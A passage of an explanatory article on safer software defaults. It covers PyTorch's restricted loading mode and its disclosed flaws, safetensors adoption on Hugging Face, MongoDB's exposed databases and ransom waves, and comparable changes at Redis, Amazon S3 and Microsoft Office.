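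PyTorch also lets users change this behavior through environment variables, without editing code. One variable restores the old default wherever the code doesn't specify a setting. The other forces the restricted mode on every call, even if a library has turned it off. A company could use the second variable to find libraries that, like flair, turn off the restricted mode, although those libraries' models would stop loading until someone approved the necessary functions.

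Kellas and colleagues propose a less disruptive restriction. Their system, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and allows only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, considerably more than PyTorch's general list allowed. But about a fifth of the harmless models failed to load, so users would still need a way to bypass the restriction.

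### Flaws in the safer mode

In April 2025, three months after the new default, PyTorch disclosed that an attacker could run code even in the restricted mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6 had already fixed it, so developers who upgraded got both the new default and the fix.

Developers who had followed the earlier notice but stayed on version 2.4 or 2.5 were using the recommended setting, yet a malicious file could still take over their machines. In a report included in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the researcher points out that people used this setting because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

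A second flaw followed in January 2026. It let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.

PyTorch has since become more cautious in its security claims. The security policy distributed with version 2.6 called the restricted mode "secure to our knowledge" but acknowledged that it had a larger attack surface than safer file formats. The current *torch.load* documentation tells developers never to load data from an untrusted source, with no exception for the restricted mode.

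The new default is still a large improvement. Under the old one, an attacker only had to use pickle as designed, so PyTorch's maintainers had no bug to fix. Now the attacker has to find a bug in the restricted mode, which the maintainers can fix and announce with a CVE.

However, a protective setting can make people overconfident. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, asked 53 practitioners how comfortable they would be loading a shared model, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared PyTorch's setting with `safe_mode` in Keras, another library for building models:

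| Setting | Average comfort when off | Average comfort when on |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Keras's `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 |

The word "safe" may have helped reassure people, although the PyTorch question also mentioned that users would have to get the model's code separately. But Digregorio and colleagues found several ways around Keras's `safe_mode`, and Keras silently ignored the setting for files in an older format. Google's security team told them not to rely on the setting for that level of protection and conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

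### Safetensors and the decline of pickle files

PyTorch's new default limits what a pickle file can do. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem by storing only data. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header followed by the raw numbers, with no instructions for Python to carry out. A program can also load just part of the file, which saves memory, so developers had a reason to switch even if they didn't care about security. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that performance was part of the format's appeal, but it advises developers to check that a model still works after conversion.

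Two studies measured how many popular Hugging Face repositories contain pickle files:

| Study | Repositories examined | Share with pickle files |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | Those of any age, in March 2025 | 44.9% |
| Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO* | Those created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 9.3% |

Both studies counted repositories with about 1,000 or more downloads a month, but Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones, while Kellas and colleagues included old ones whose owners may never convert their files. The studies also identified pickle files in different ways, so comparing their results doesn't give a before-and-after measurement of PyTorch's change. The figures still suggest that people publishing popular new models now mostly avoid pickle.

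Safetensors probably contributed more to this than PyTorch's default did. Ordinary weights in a pickle file still load in the restricted mode, so most publishers didn't need to change formats when PyTorch 2.6 came out. Many leading language models already used safetensors by default.

Neither study measured how often people load files unsafely, and download counts are a poor substitute. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites figures showing that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, and the counts don't show which version people loaded.

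Safetensors doesn't protect against the custom code that Siddiq and colleagues studied. A developer can load the weights from a harmless file and still let the publisher's code run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

### MongoDB's open databases

MongoDB is a database popular with web developers, partly because it is quick to set up. In early versions, a new installation had no password and accepted connections from any network the machine was on. This was convenient on a developer's laptop, but on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, it let anyone on the internet read or delete the data.

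MongoDB told administrators in its documentation to turn on access control and limit which machines could connect, but many did not. In early 2015, students at Saarland University in Germany found nearly 40,000 open MongoDB databases. That July, John Matherly, founder of the internet search engine Shodan, counted about 30,000, holding almost 600 terabytes of data.

MongoDB changed which connections the database accepts in two steps. "Localhost" means that only programs on the same machine can connect:

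| Version | Official Linux packages (RPM and DEB) | Other official downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.6 | Any network | Any network |
| 2.6 to 3.4, from April 2014 | Localhost | Any network |
| 3.6 onward, from late 2017 | Localhost | Localhost |

The first step did not stop the exposure. When Matherly repeated the scan in December 2015, the number of exposed servers had risen to about 35,000, and many of them ran version 3.0, which was newer than the safer packages. Matherly suggested that administrators were changing the setting, or upgrading the software while keeping an old configuration file. Others may have installed version 3.0 from a download that still had the old default.

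Attackers began exploiting open databases on a large scale around the start of 2017. They deleted the data and left a note demanding bitcoin, at first about $200 worth. The security researcher Victor Gevers and others tracked the attacks, which reached more than 27,000 servers within a couple of weeks. Some attackers had never copied the data, so victims who paid them got nothing back. Another wave hit about 26,000 servers that September. MongoDB extended the localhost default to all its downloads a few months later, more than three years after the first step.

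Even then, many databases stayed open. In July 2020, an attacker left ransom notes on about 22,900 of them, nearly half of all MongoDB databases reachable online. In early 2026, the security company Flare found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, of which about 3,100 required no password. Attackers had already wiped nearly half of those.

The problem has therefore shrunk a lot, but the scans used different methods and can't show how much the default contributed. Many companies also moved to hosted databases that require a login, and other administrators learned from the attacks to secure theirs.

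MongoDB's new default also had a weakness that PyTorch's did not, because the database still doesn't require a password once an administrator allows network connections. Many administrators have to allow them, since a company's website and database often run on different machines. The startup message about other machines being unable to connect includes the option that lets them, `--bind_ip_all`, so an administrator can expose the database by following the message. The official Docker image sets this option automatically, because other containers couldn't reach the database without it.

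Redis, another database, adopted a better default in 2016. If an administrator has set neither a password nor a specific network address, Redis refuses connections from other machines and returns an error message with the reason. MongoDB could have required a password whenever the database accepts outside connections. That would have broken more existing installations, but it would have protected the users most at risk.

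### When changing the default works

Amazon and Microsoft changed defaults for far more people. Amazon's storage service S3 had always kept new storage areas private, but customers often made them public by mistake. Since April 2023, S3 has also blocked public access to every new storage area until its owner removes the block, while older ones keep their previous settings. Microsoft met more resistance when it blocked macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. Users could previously run them with one click on a warning bar. Microsoft started blocking them in the spring of 2022, paused in July after complaints, and resumed later that month with clearer instructions. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in email attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, before the block had reached most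 users. Attackers switched to other file types, such as disk images, apparently in anticipation of the block.

A new default is easiest to accept when the safe option does the same job as the old one. PyTorch users who load ordinary weights lose nothing in the restricted mode, and safetensors can save them memory. MongoDB's localhost setting works for a developer on one machine, but it blocks connections from a website hosted on another. The allowlist proposed for MCP's SDKs would likewise restrict applications that let users add their own servers.

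A safer default also works better when few people need the unsafe function, because every exception gives people who write libraries or tutorials a reason to turn the protection off for everyone. PyTorch could reduce these exceptions by adding more harmless functions to its list of allowed functions. But each addition gives attackers another function to try to exploit, and the flaws in the restricted mode show that even a short list is hard to secure.

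Developers who need the function should get a warning before it stops working. PyTorch's six months of notices were a reasonable compromise, although they annoyed people who couldn't change the code. LangChain gave less time when it changed its loading defaults in a routine update, which is easier to justify when attackers could exploit a serious flaw in the meantime. A vendor can also restrict a function by asking the user to confirm. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the function that loads models from PyTorch Hub began doing this in version 2.11 for code from unfamiliar sources, which it had previously run with only a warning.

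Overrides of a safe default should be easy for other people to see. A reviewer can search a project for `weights_only=False`, and Bandit's *B614* check automatically looks for unsafe calls to `torch.load`. But checking the project's own code won't find an override inside the flair library or one set through an environment variable. Vendors could help by having the program report at startup when a library has turned off a protection.

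A safer default doesn't protect people who don't upgrade. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, one release of the operating system supplied PyTorch 1.13.1, in which the restricted mode exists but is off by default. The next release supplied version 2.6.0, which has the safer default but also the second flaw. After the first flaw became public, at least one developer asked how to apply the fix to version 2.1.2 without upgrading. Digregorio and colleagues found a similar pattern with Keras. After a critical security fix, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

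Breaking changes can make this worse, because a developer whose program fails after an upgrade may go back to the old version. Vendors can reduce that risk by releasing security fixes for the old version too, at least until most projects have adapted to the new default. They also need advisories that reach people still on old versions. The image-recognition company Ultralytics told its users about PyTorch's first CVE in *Community Notice*. It advised them to upgrade if they could, and otherwise to assess their risk and load weights only from official, trusted sources.
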